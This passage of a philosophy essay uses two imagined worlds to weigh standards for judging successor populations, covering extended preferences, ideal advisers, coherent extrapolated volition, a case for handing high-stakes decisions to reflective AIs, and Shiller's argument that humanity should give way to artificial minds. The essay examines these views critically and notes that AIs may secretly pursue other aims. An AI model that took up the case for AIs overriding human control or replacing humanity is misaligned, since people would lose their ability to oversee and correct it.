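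This rule gives a clear answer when people would like one life and dislike the other. If H's people were pleased with H and C's people were miserable in C, the council could see who was better off without a common unit. But both populations are content, so the rule requires comparing 8 with 9, and the ratings do not support that comparison.

Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring how strongly someone favours a life by comparing it with something she is indifferent towards. This would help to fix a zero point for each scale but not the size of its units, so the council would still have to decide whether the gap between indifference and delight was as large for C's people as for H's. Evidence about behaviour, feelings and the brain might help if the two populations were similar enough,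 but it would help less with beings of a very different kind.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, raises another objection, this one to a later version of Bykvist's view, which concerns different periods of one life. She distinguishes two kinds of attitude a person can have to another period. A young woman who loves grapes may know that she will dislike them when she is old. She may rate having grapes highly because she would enjoy them now, without minding whether her older self gets any. In that case, her older self can dislike grapes without the two disagreeing. But if she does mind what her older self will have, Moreno sees no good reason to exclude that attitude when assessing how well off she is while young.

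The 3 that H's people give C is ambiguous in the same way. They may mean only that they would be unhappy in C. C's people could agree and add that they would be unhappy in H. On this reading, each population is best suited to its own world, and the ratings aren't evidence of a disagreement about which world is better. But H's people might object to C existing at all, even for people who like it. Barry's horror at the plastic trees is of this kind, since he was not worried about having to live among them.

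Moreno distinguishes how well off a person is during a period from how good that period is for her, given all her attitudes towards it. The council can similarly distinguish how well off C's people would be from whether C is a good world. Its own distaste for C is irrelevant to the first question. It may be relevant to the second, but so may the approval of C's people, which supports the opposite answer.

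### Comparing whole lives with their tastes

The economist John Harsanyi developed an approach that might supply a common scale. People compare whole lives, including the tastes of those who live them. Economists and philosophers call preferences between such lives extended preferences. Someone from H would compare living in H as a person who loves forests with living in C as a person who loves its concerts and finds forests dull. She might then rate life in C at 7 instead of 3, because she would no longer be imagining how much she would miss the trees.

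If everyone had the same extended preferences, they would put the lives of both populations on one scale. Harsanyi thought that people would agree once the descriptions of those lives included everything that causes their tastes to differ. The philosopher John Broome objected that including the cause of a preference in the description does not make it the object of that preference. A woman may prefer a scholar's life to a trader's because she grew up among scholars. She can still prefer the scholar's life when the description of each life includes the upbringing that would make a person enjoy it.

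The people of H and C could disagree in this way. H's people might think that a person who does not miss forests is worse off for not missing them. C's people might think that someone who longs for forests is wasting feelings she could give to music or friends. Each population would understand that the other enjoys its life, but they would rank the two lives differently. Bykvist makes a similar point about ideals. Someone who wants to be honest later in life wants this even for a future in which she has become dishonest and no longer cares. She can imagine having different values without giving up the ones she has.

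Extended preferences do remove one source of disagreement, people's tendency to imagine living another life with their own tastes. If the council's members rated C at 3 only because they pictured themselves there without trees, they should revise the rating. But if they still rated C low after accurately imagining a C person's pleasures, they would be expressing an ideal that C's people do not share.

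### Chains of improvement

Economists face the same difficulty whenever people's tastes depend on what they are used to consuming. People may prefer whichever of two baskets of goods they are used to, and von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, asks which basket is really better. He compares the difficulty to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table.

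His answer relies on chains of improvement. A move from one basket to another is an improvement if people used to the first basket prefer the second. Once they get used to the second, the next move is an improvement only if they prefer it with their new tastes. If such chains could run in a circle, people could welcome every move and end up where they started, and it would be hard to say they had made progress.

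Von Weizsäcker proves that the chains are not circular if preferences are adaptive. By this he means that preferences favour the status quo, whereas Elster saw adaptation as a way to escape frustration. People tend to resist change, but once a change has happened they get used to it and resist leaving the new position. So if they would welcome a move beforehand, they will still prefer its result afterwards.

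The theorem also requires, among other conditions, that preferences are continuous and that people always want more of something. Without these conditions, welcome moves can lead in a circle. Suppose there are only three options, X, Y and Z. People used to X prefer Y to X and X to Z. People used to Y prefer Z to Y and Y to X, and people used to Z prefer X to Z and Z to Y. People would then welcome each move from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z back to X, and would still approve of it afterwards. The conditions that rule this out may hold for baskets of goods whose amounts can vary gradually, but they need not hold for a choice among three whole worlds.

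Conversely, another of his theorems shows that if the chains never form loops, and what people eventually buy on a given budget does not depend on their initial tastes, then their preferences must be adaptive. There is also a measure, which he calls V, that is higher for one basket than another when a chain of improvements leads from the second to the first. V stays the same as people's tastes change, so economists can use it much as they would use a fixed preference.

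If H and C are the only worlds, the result does not rank them. Neither world's people want to move to the other, so there is no improvement in either direction. There are also no circles, but only because there are no welcome moves to form one.

An intermediate world could change this. Suppose world M has woods beside every town but concert halls elsewhere, and people's ratings are as follows.

| | Rating of H | Rating of M | Rating of C |
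|---|---|---|---|
| People used to H | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| People used to M | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| People used to C | 4 | 6 | 9 |

H's people would welcome a move to M and, once used to M, would welcome a move to C. C would then count as an improvement on H, though H's people would have rejected it at the start. But C's people might also welcome a move to a different intermediate world and, once used to it, welcome a move to H. The original ratings are compatible with a chain of such moves from H to C, one from C to H, or neither. If the conditions of von Weizsäcker's theorem hold, there cannot be chains in both directions, but the theorem does not determine which chain exists, if either does.

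In his lecture *Welfare Economics bei endogenen Präferenzen* (2001), von Weizsäcker makes the stronger claim that, under some further assumptions, his concept of progress can rank all baskets of goods. This result does not automatically extend to H and C, which differ in who exists as well as in what people consume. He also recognises that where people end up may depend on the tastes they started with, in which case they are likely to settle on a basket that is better than anything close to it but not the best overall. H and C could both be stopping places of this kind, where each population would not welcome any small change to its own world.

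Even if a chain led from H to C, one could doubt that it made C better. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even when they know their preferences will change along the way. This is plausible for someone whose taste in coffee becomes more refined as she earns more, but less so for H's people. Although they rate M at 9, they rate C at 3, and they could reasonably refuse to move to M if they knew the move would lead their grandchildren to C.

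Von Weizsäcker also describes innovations that most people would reject in advance but consider improvements once they are used to them. Such a product may be a real improvement, and people who have tried both it and the old one are often good judges of that. But founding C over the objections of H's people would fit the same description, as would founding H over the objections of C's people. In each case, those who grew up in the new world would agree that its founders had been right. The council cannot tell which verdict to believe without some standard besides the two populations' preferences.

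## Judging successors by present or by reflective values

The council can try to break the tie between H and C with a standard that does not depend on what either world's inhabitants prefer. It might use the values its members hold now, or the values they would hold if they were fully informed and had thought carefully. The council could judge a world bad by either standard, even if its people were entirely content with it.

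### Judging from the values we have

Anyone who compares two worlds has to use her own values, because she has no others. Even a council member who defers to C's people does so because she thinks deference is right, which is itself one of her present values. A woman who cares about forests still cares about them after learning that nobody in C will miss them, so to judge C by its own people's values, she would have to pretend that she didn't care.

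Some people find this attitude domineering. The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who worry about AI's dangers of treating AIs as outsiders and of wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort.

The argument for the present standard also allows a council member to hold her present values while wanting to correct them. A historian, likewise, can work only from the beliefs she has, but she expects some of them to be false and goes to the archive to find out which. Wanting to correct one's values makes sense even if there are no objective facts about value. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that someone who denies such facts can speak of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection, instead of the correct moral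 view. So a council member who begins with the present standard and thinks she may be mistaken has a reason to move to the reflective one.

### How earlier societies would have judged ours

History suggests that she is probably mistaken about something. The philosopher Evan Williams challenges readers to name a society other than their own that did not systematically oppress people for irrelevant reasons, start unnecessary wars or approve of torture. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) quotes this challenge in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* and adds that it would be very suspicious if ours were the first society not to go badly wrong.

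Many past societies would also have condemned ours. A devout villager from 1300 who saw a modern city might notice mainly the empty churches, the unmarried couples and the daughters who defy their fathers, and rate it 2 out of 10. Few people today would think his rating counted against the city. But if his generation had been able to make later generations keep its values, the city would not exist.

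This objection relies on modern values to call past societies wrong, even though it is meant to cast doubt on modern values. That is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a person can be sure of some values and doubtful of others. She may be certain that slavery was wrong and still suspect that she has overlooked something just as serious, such as animal suffering. The objection is a reason not to treat present values as complete, but people can still rely on the ones they have examined most thoroughly.

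A sceptic could go further and call moral progress an illusion. Suppose a society's values on some question move one step in the same direction each century, and people rate a society at 10 minus the number of steps between its values and their own.

| | Rating of the 1st century | Rating of the 3rd century | Rating of the 5th century |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of the 1st century | 10 | 8 | 6 |
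| People of the 3rd century | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| People of the 5th century | 6 | 8 | 10 |

People in the fifth century look back on a steady rise from 6 to 10 and call it progress, but people in the first century, if they could foresee the same history, would call it a decline from 10 to 6. The numbers would be the same whether the society was moving away from slavery or towards it.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies this point to modern liberal values. Whatever process produced those values also produced the people who now admire them, so their admiration is no surprise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways liberal values could have spread without anyone discovering a moral truth. Luck may have played a part, since modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Industrial economies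 may favour liberal values, in which case the trend could end when the economy changes. People may also have adopted liberal values under pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Even people who are confident of one moral theory may find less progress than they expect. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the example of a total utilitarian looking at history. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people, so on this view the move to smaller families may have prevented an enormous amount of happiness. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and it now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

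Past reforms often came about because the people suffering protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens and people who will never exist cannot do this. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that makers could design artificial minds never to complain, and even to enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad. If a population is content with a bad arrangement, the usual source of reform is missing.

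The possibility of drift weakens both the present standard and the own-lights standard, because under each, judges rate their own values highest, whatever those values are. If C's people descended from H's through centuries of slow change, H's people would probably rate C low and C's people would rate it high, whether the change had been an improvement or a disaster.

Some changes of values are more than drift. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style article about what a very advanced AI should aim for, suggests a way to recognise moral improvement without assuming in advance where it leads. It proposes counting a change as improvement if it comes from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. By this measure, a villager who stops burning witches because he learns what causes crop failure has improved, but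 one who stops because it has gone out of fashion has not.

### The ideal adviser

Philosophers first worked out the idea of informed preference as an account of what is good for one person. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives some of the examples that make it attractive. A thirsty man no longer wants a drink when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses that desire on learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. In each case the later desire seems better, and the new information seems to be the reason.

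A person's good can't just be whatever she would want if she knew everything. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and wouldn't want to look it up. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what the informed version would want for the uninformed one. On his account, a person's good is what he would "want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning.

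Connie Rosati calls theories of this kind ideal-adviser theories. The council could extend them from lives to worlds by asking which world its members' ideal advisers would tell it to create.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, discusses choices between very different lives, such as one in the arts and one in business, where each choice would make the chooser a different person. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, describes two objections she makes to ideal advisers, one of which is that a person may not care about what her adviser cares about. For example, a blunt woman's adviser must be able to empathise with her friends to understand how much she hurts them. If the woman herself has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would move someone who hates chocolate.

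Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. To fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, the adviser would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. This is a serious problem for the council, because its adviser would have to feel both a longing for forests and boredom with them.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He adds that her objections apply only to theories that require all the information there is. A theory that required only what the person herself can know might avoid them. But disagreement between H and C could then be permanent, if H's people could not appreciate C's pleasures and C's people could not appreciate woods.

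The philosopher David Sobel raised four further objections in 1994, which crazy88 and a co-author summarise. First, a person's outlook changes with time, so she has many ideal advisers, and they may disagree. Second, some lives may be impossible to judge without living them, and living one may spoil a person's judgement of another. An adviser might avoid this by living each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recovering all the memories at the end, but a life remembered alongside many others may seem very different from how it felt at the time. Third, the process might drive the adviser mad. Fourth, an adviser who had experienced far better lives might think that an ordinary person would be better off dead, much as someone might despair at the prospect of severe brain damage.

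Crazy88 and the co-author answer most of these objections by replacing the single adviser with a parliament of many simulated versions of a person, each of whom has developed along a different path. No version has to live every life, and the versions settle disagreements by voting and trading. Crazy88 and the co-author admit that the worry about the adviser's contempt for ordinary lives remains, and that selecting versions at random might produce a "vote by the mad" if most of the possible lives would drive a person insane.

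Another reply is to expect less of the adviser. In *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's paper, Gwern points out that the argument requires an adviser who never errs. One commenter suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better. This is reasonable for careers but would be a disappointing answer for the council, since it might apply to H and C.

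Murphy (1999) quotes a deeper worry of Sobel's, that the limitations the theory removes play a fundamental role in how people come to value things. Someone may love a local wood partly because her life is short and she has spent most of it nearby. A version of her who perfectly understood every forest and every concert hall might know more about woods, but it is not obvious that this version's values would represent hers.

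David Enoch, in an objection Gwern also quotes, asks why we should prefer a person's idealised preferences to her actual ones if her preferences create value. People make sure a watch's battery is charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, the battery would not matter. Likewise, improving a person's judgement makes sense if her judgement tracks an independent truth about value.

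Someone who thinks value comes from preferences can justify correcting those that rest on false beliefs. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. Someone with this view can say that she is mistaken about what she is choosing, so information helps her get what she was really after. This justifies correcting people's beliefs about what they want, but it is much harder to use it to justify replacing the want with another one after a million years of thought.

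### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies the idea of informed preference to the whole of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, proposes that a very powerful AI should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He also imagines that people had "grown up farther together", so the AI should not model each person reasoning alone.

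Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. We can easily infer that Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was, because learning this would change him so little. Working out what he would want after years of education had overturned most of his beliefs would be much harder.

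Yudkowsky names three things that make such inferences less reliable. *Distance* is how hard the result would be to explain to the person as he is now. *Spread* is how much the result varies with chance or with decisions he has not yet made. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as in someone who would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he did not.

The AI would act only where people's informed wishes agreed strongly enough. It would consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, so this AI should prevent that, but it need not decide which pizza toppings people eat.

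Combining people's informed wishes can still go badly wrong. In a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a problem in one version of the parliamentary model. In that version, members bargain knowing that a random member becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of members want to create a hell, worth −100 to everyone else, while the other 99% would create a heaven worth 1. If bargaining fails, the expected result for the majority is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would be better off with an empty universe worth 0, so a tiny group of malicious members could demand almost everything.

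Yudkowsky also thinks the AI should listen to "no" more readily than to "yes". If our distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying all the cheesecakes, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. By this rule, the council should hesitate to destroy every forest even if there is only a moderate chance that its members' wiser selves would regret it, and it has less reason to fill a planet with something strange that those selves might praise.

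The proposal still requires choosing whose values to start from. Arbital specifies the wishes of humans who currently exist. The AI would extrapolate from the values of whichever population built it, H's or C's.

### When reflection ends in different places

Suppose H's people rated C at 3 partly because they imagined how much they would miss the trees, and C's people rated H at 4 partly because they did not know how much pleasure a wood can give. If both groups corrected these mistakes on reflection, they might disagree less but still not agree.

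| | Rating of H | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|
| H's people now | 8 | 3 |
| H's people after reflection | 8 | 6 |
| C's people now | 4 | 9 |
| C's people after reflection | 6 | 9 |

The gap between the worlds has shrunk from five points to two for H's people and three for C's, but each population still prefers its own world. If neither has made further factual mistakes, the reflective standard ranks H higher when H's people apply it and C higher when C's people do.

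What to conclude from this depends on what moral judgements are. Moral realists, who think there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks, would say that the populations cannot both be right, and that both are wrong if the worlds are equally good. On this view, at least one population has missed something, or began with values so distorted that no amount of thought could correct them. The council would need further evidence to find out which population this is.

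Constructivists deny that value exists independently of those who value things. They think a judgement about value is correct if the valuer's own point of view, properly worked out, commits her to it. Some, following Kant, think that anyone who values anything is committed to certain principles, such as respect for other persons. H's and C's people would then have to agree on those principles, and a world that violated them would be bad from both points of view. But principles that every valuer must accept are unlikely to settle whether forests are better than concert halls. Other constructivists, closer to Hume, think that everything depends on the values a person starts with. They would say that each world is better from the point of view of its own people, and that there is no further question about which is really better.

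Relativists reach a similar conclusion, but they need not ask what a society's standards would become after reflection. They think that moral judgements are true or false only relative to some set of standards, such as those of a society. On this view, the approval of C's people can show only that C is good by C's standards, and H's people can still say truly, by their own standards, that C is bad. Nor does relativism require the council to be neutral, since its members also have standards and can act on them.

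In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) considers the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. This had been something like his best guess about the nature of ethics, but he has come to doubt that it can provide an authoritative standard without strong assumptions about how reflection would turn out. One problem he names is indeterminacy. A council member might prefer H if she first spent ten years studying biology, but C if she spent them studying music. She could say that only one of these was the proper way to reflect, but she would need a reason, and that reason might come from the values she was trying to test.

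### Whether reflection will converge

The disagreement would matter less if reflection nearly always led people to the same conclusions. Many people seem to expect this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a dictator would probably work out what was good and pursue it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, they argue that such widespread agreement is unlikely.

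One argument holds that present agreement about values is misleading. People with very different values all want health and wealth, but often because these are useful for getting other things. As people become able to get exactly what they want, the ends themselves will matter more. A hedonist might design lives of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, while someone who cares about satisfying preferences would design very different ones. People today have also done very little moral reflection. Small differences between their values could grow as they reflect more, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

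If moral realism is true, the evidence might lead people to agree on the correct view. But that view might strike most people as strange, and they could accept it without being motivated to act on it, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. Even if moral beliefs always motivate, people might avoid learning the truth so they wouldn't have to change.

If realism is false, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect convergence. To converge, even two people who become classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to depart from them. Shared human preferences seem far too imprecise to settle all these questions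 in the same way.

This argument is strongest for its original purpose, reaching a future that is close to the best possible. On this view, small disagreements about what is best could lose most of the available value. The council has an easier task, because it only has to rank two worlds. People who disagree about the best possible experience can still agree that a world of constant famine is worse than a world of plenty. Reflection may therefore be a good guide to whether C is terrible even if it is a poor guide to whether C is slightly better than H.

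MacAskill and Moorhouse also find it implausible that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. If anything could bring billions of different humans to the same precise view, it is more likely to be some feature of the world, such as the force of the arguments, which could also bring other minds to that view. On this reasoning, C's people being artificial or strangely brought up would not by itself be a reason to expect that they could never agree with H's people, though it doesn't follow that they will.

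### Leaving the decision to reflective AIs

Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic about reflection by AIs. In the 2026 essay, written during a visit to Forethought, the blogger argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. Such AIs could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and much faster. People should hand over these decisions only after they have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims and the AIs have proved themselves on less important decisions.

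If there are moral facts, the AIs would discover and follow them. If there are none, they would seek a compromise among the moral theories that humans would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would accept the total view after such reflection, its supporters would hold half the seats in an imaginary parliament that decided what the AIs should do.

One objection is that the AIs' conclusions may be alien. They might say that the council should create C, or something far stranger, and the council might not care about their reasons. Bentham's Bulldog offers several replies.

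One proposal is that people and AIs could divide the universe. Most people care mainly about what happens on and near Earth, so they could keep the solar system while the AIs used distant galaxies for whatever they found to be best. This would satisfy someone who only wants not to live in C herself, but not someone who, like Barry, is horrified that such a world should exist at all. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that people might be horrified if the best use of space turned out to be a vast population with lives barely worth living. Dividing the universe would reduce what people lose if the AIs are wrong, but it would not show that the AIs are right.

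Another reply is that values will change unless people lock in their present ones, which would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. Without a lock, the values that survive will probably be those that spread best, and these may be just as alien as anything the AIs would recommend, with less chance of being right. This is a good answer to people who compare reflective AIs with a future that keeps their own values forever. But not all change is equally alien. A woman may accept that her great-grandchildren will disagree with her and still prefer that their values develop by steps that each generation could understand and reject. People's attachment to humanity may also give them reason to care who does the reflecting, as well as what they conclude.

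Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if moral truths exist, an idealised version of you would care about them, so you have reason to care about them now, just as Loeb's thirsty man has reason not to drink the poison even before he learns what it is. But the thirsty man already aims to stay alive. Rosati's example of the person who hates chocolate seems closer to the hard case, in which reflection changes a person's aims. A realist can reply that moral truth, unlike a taste for chocolate, has authority over people who do not care about it. This reply is consistent, but it assumes realism and helps the council only if the AIs have in fact found the truth.

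Bentham's Bulldog suggests first making sure that the AIs are good at philosophy, perhaps by asking professional philosophers whether they are better than the best humans, and then asking the AIs whether there are moral truths. This brings back the standard of present values. H's philosophers would probably judge an AI partly by whether its arguments seemed good to them, and C's philosophers might approve a different AI. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wise AI to a beginner's veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. But we know that the best chess programs are better than people because they win games, and ethics has no comparable test. The blogger acknowledges that answers in ethics are hard to check, and regards this as a difficult technical problem that people may be able to solve.

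The blogger adds that the objection affects few people, because those who believe in moral facts usually want to follow them, whatever they turn out to be. This is hard to reconcile with the same essay's argument that humans should not keep control because most of them have little interest in doing whatever is best. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suspect that most people today would think the idea of pursuing the good, whatever it is, makes no sense, expect their views to survive reflection, or find their idealised selves undesirably alien. The objection that these selves are alien therefore probably affects a great many people.

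People who do not believe in moral facts may worry that reflection would make their values more consistent than they want them to be. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if reason requires consistency, they should welcome the change, and if it does not, AIs that are good at philosophy will not insist on it. The second half of this reply is weak, because if there is no fact about how much consistency matters, the AIs' attitude to it may simply come from their training.

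These replies make a reasonable case that strangeness alone is not evidence of error. A conclusion might be correct even if it seems alien to us, as religious freedom might have seemed to the villager from 1300. But C's people could defend C in the same way, and so could the people of any world that went badly wrong. The council needs some way to tell whether an unfamiliar change is an improvement or a mistake.

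### Tests that several views can share

The council can look for tests that people will accept even if they disagree about what value is. Drawing on Arbital's three kinds of improvement, in knowledge, argument and self-understanding, it could ask whether people would still approve of their world if they had full information about it, knew how they came to approve of it, and were acquainted with the alternatives.

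A realist can treat approval that survives the tests as better evidence of the truth. A constructivist can regard the tests as part of working out what people are committed to valuing. Many relativists can use them too, because most societies already distrust approval that depends on ignorance or deceit. The tests should also appeal to defenders of the own-lights standard, since the inhabitants still do the judging. H's people face the same tests as C's people, so nobody can dismiss C just because it is unfamiliar.

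Full information is the easiest test to apply. C's people know in general what both worlds are like, but they may not know that the plastic turf is slowly poisoning their children. If they would no longer approve after learning this, the council could discount their current approval under almost any theory.

Geuss tests people's values against knowledge of where those values came from. H's people might also find this test uncomfortable if they discovered that much of their love of wild forests came from a fashion in painting.

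Acquaintance is harder to arrange, for the reasons Rosati and Sobel give. Living in another world may change a person so much that she can no longer judge her first one fairly. Running the test in both directions would reduce this problem. For example, 100 young people from each world could live in the other for five years, return home for five, and then choose where to settle.

| Possible result | People from H who settle in H | People from C who settle in H |
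|---|---|---|
| Both groups favour H | 90 | 70 |
| Each group favours the world it comes from | 90 | 10 |
| Each group favours the world it visited | 10 | 90 |

The first result would be good evidence for H as a place to live, since most of C's young people would have chosen it despite their upbringing and after a chance to get used to C again. The second would suggest that early upbringing decides which world people prefer, or that each world suits its own people. The third might mean only that people that age enjoy novelty. The council would also have to ask the young people for their reasons, because someone may settle in H for a husband she met there and have no opinion about the trees.

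All three tests are better at exposing a bad world than at proving that a world is good. People's contentment with C is much weaker evidence if their approval fails any of the tests, but even if it passes them all, C might still lack something its people can't appreciate, or be worse in a way that affects no one there. And if C's makers built people who could never come to like anything else, all 100 visitors would return to C however good H was.

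## Replacing humanity with artificial minds

Unlike the council's empty planet, Earth already has inhabitants, and most of them expect human beings to go on living here after they die. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that humans should eventually give way to artificial minds. In such a replacement, one population would take over another's place and resources, with or without violence. If the new minds were happy with whatever they made of the planet, people might be tempted to conclude that the world was no worse for the change.

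Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, defends replacing humanity with artificial minds by appealing to how good those minds' lives could be and to what people owe to future generations. He does not rely on the minds' own satisfaction to show that their world would be good.

### Shiller's argument

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish.
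2. It will be comparatively easy to create them without the failings that afflict human beings.
3. If we can make the lives of future generations much better without giving up much ourselves, we ought to, even when this changes who will exist.
4. Therefore, once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should bring about human extinction and devote our resources to them.

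Shiller calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle and the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

The first premise covers everything about a mind that might matter morally, including consciousness, creativity, free will and the capacity for happiness. Shiller imagines artificial creatures that fall in love and write novels full of self-doubt. He recognises that consciousness is the most controversial part and only sketches a defence of it. Neurons seem to control human behaviour, and engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, so enough artificial neurons in the right arrangement should act as a person does. Whether they would feel anything is debatable. But we credit animals with experiences when similar processes make them behave as we do, and Shiller thinks we would be under considerable pressure to say the same of the artificial creatures.

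Shiller supports the second premise by pointing to evolution, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. Human bodies wear out, and people give in to temptations against their own interests, want to be what they cannot be, and treat one another cruelly. He thinks intelligent beings need not have these flaws, so designers could create minds that were wise, caring, emotionally stable and permanently healthy.

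Shiller supports the third premise with a more widely accepted principle, that we should not improve our own well-being in ways that harm future generations far more than they help us. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the climate for economic gain, even though the people who suffer most from it will owe their existence to that choice. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this duty not to harm the future has no good reason to reject a duty to benefit it.

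His argument relies on the non-identity problem. If one policy leads to a population at welfare 40 and another to a different population at 60, choosing the first makes nobody worse off. If it is still wrong to choose the first for a small gain to ourselves, the reason must be that 60 is higher than 40. By the same reasoning, we should choose a population at 90 over one at 60.

One might answer that the future is already on a certain course, and that we are permitted to leave it there but not to turn it towards something worse. Shiller replies that when the future depends so heavily on what we do, it is not obvious that it has any such course. He adds that most policies with large effects on the distant future will do both good and harm. If the harm counted and the good did not, we might have to reject policies that were beneficial on the whole.

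Someone could also accept the duty not to harm without the duty to benefit by setting a threshold, so that each generation owes its successors decent lives. A policy that left them at 40, without clean water, would breach this duty, but one that left them at 60 would not, even if 90 was possible. This view explains what is wrong with heating the climate, and it allows good effects to outweigh bad ones among people below the threshold. But it only partly answers Shiller, because he leaves open whether we are obliged to replace ourselves. He claims only that it would be the good and decent thing to do, as a person might think of a gift she does not owe.

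Shiller also rules out force and suicide. He imagines generations of humans choosing to have artificial offspring, or each human generation being much smaller than the one before. He doesn't think anyone should be barred from having natural children. The last humans need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial descendants. In a footnote, he says a stronger thesis is about as plausible, namely that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth because wild animals suffer so much.

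### Better lives and contented lives

Shiller assumes that the successors' lives would be better than ours. He doesn't infer that their lives would be good from their contentment, and he even grants that people who could get whatever they wanted whenever they wanted it might have happy but meaningless lives. A defender of world C who cites him would therefore still have to show that life in C is better than life in H, and the 9 that C's people give their world isn't enough to show that.

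Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists could all accept Shiller's argument, because each could interpret "better lives" in their own way. But they would want different successors, and a list theorist might think a hedonist's blissful successors were worse off than ordinary humans. Whoever carried out the replacement would have to choose a theory of welfare first. If they chose wrongly, few humans would be left to notice, and the successors might be completely satisfied with the result.

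### Imperfection, enhancement and diversity

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes human lives better. People value overcoming obstacles, and an obstacle may be worth overcoming only if they might fail. Shiller accepts much of this but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have the ideal amount of misery. Nobody teaches children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency more later. If some limitations do improve a life, the makers of artificial minds could choose the most beneficial ones, including the ideal lifespan.

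Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that starting from scratch will probably be easier, because our bodies were not designed for easy repair, and genes and environment interact in such complex ways that removing one fault may create others. Even if it isn't easier, artificial minds could make the same resources go much further, because human bodies need a lot of food and space.

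The point about resources matters only on some views about populations. The figures below are invented and are based on the assumption that medicine could make human lives as good as artificial ones.

| | Humans as they are | Improved humans | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the planet can support | 10 billion | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Welfare of each | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Total welfare | 600 billion | 900 billion | 4,500 billion |

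If improved humans could live as well as the artificial minds that would replace them, the two outcomes would be equally good on the average view, so there would be no reason to replace humanity. The total view would favour the artificial minds because there would be more of them. Shiller says he will not explain why we have obligations to the future, and his main argument needs no particular explanation, since it compares better lives with worse ones. But if the lives would be equally good, his reply to the objection from enhancement needs something like the total view.

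The third objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller agrees that something of value would be lost if identical artificial creatures took over the whole planet. But designed creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and humans have destroyed much natural diversity. He also doubts that it is fair to create worse-off people for the sake of variety. If the human species is still worth preserving, a few small communities would be enough.

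Shiller says that his argument may be read as a *reductio*, which shows that some of its assumptions must be false because they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. He names three objections a sceptic could make. She could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had done so. She could say that we owe little to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents. Or she could say that humans have a value that nothing else can replace. He finds it hard to see what this value could be, unless it is that humans are the product of undirected natural forces, and he thinks it would be *ad hoc* to treat that as a great virtue.

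### Wanting the things we value to last

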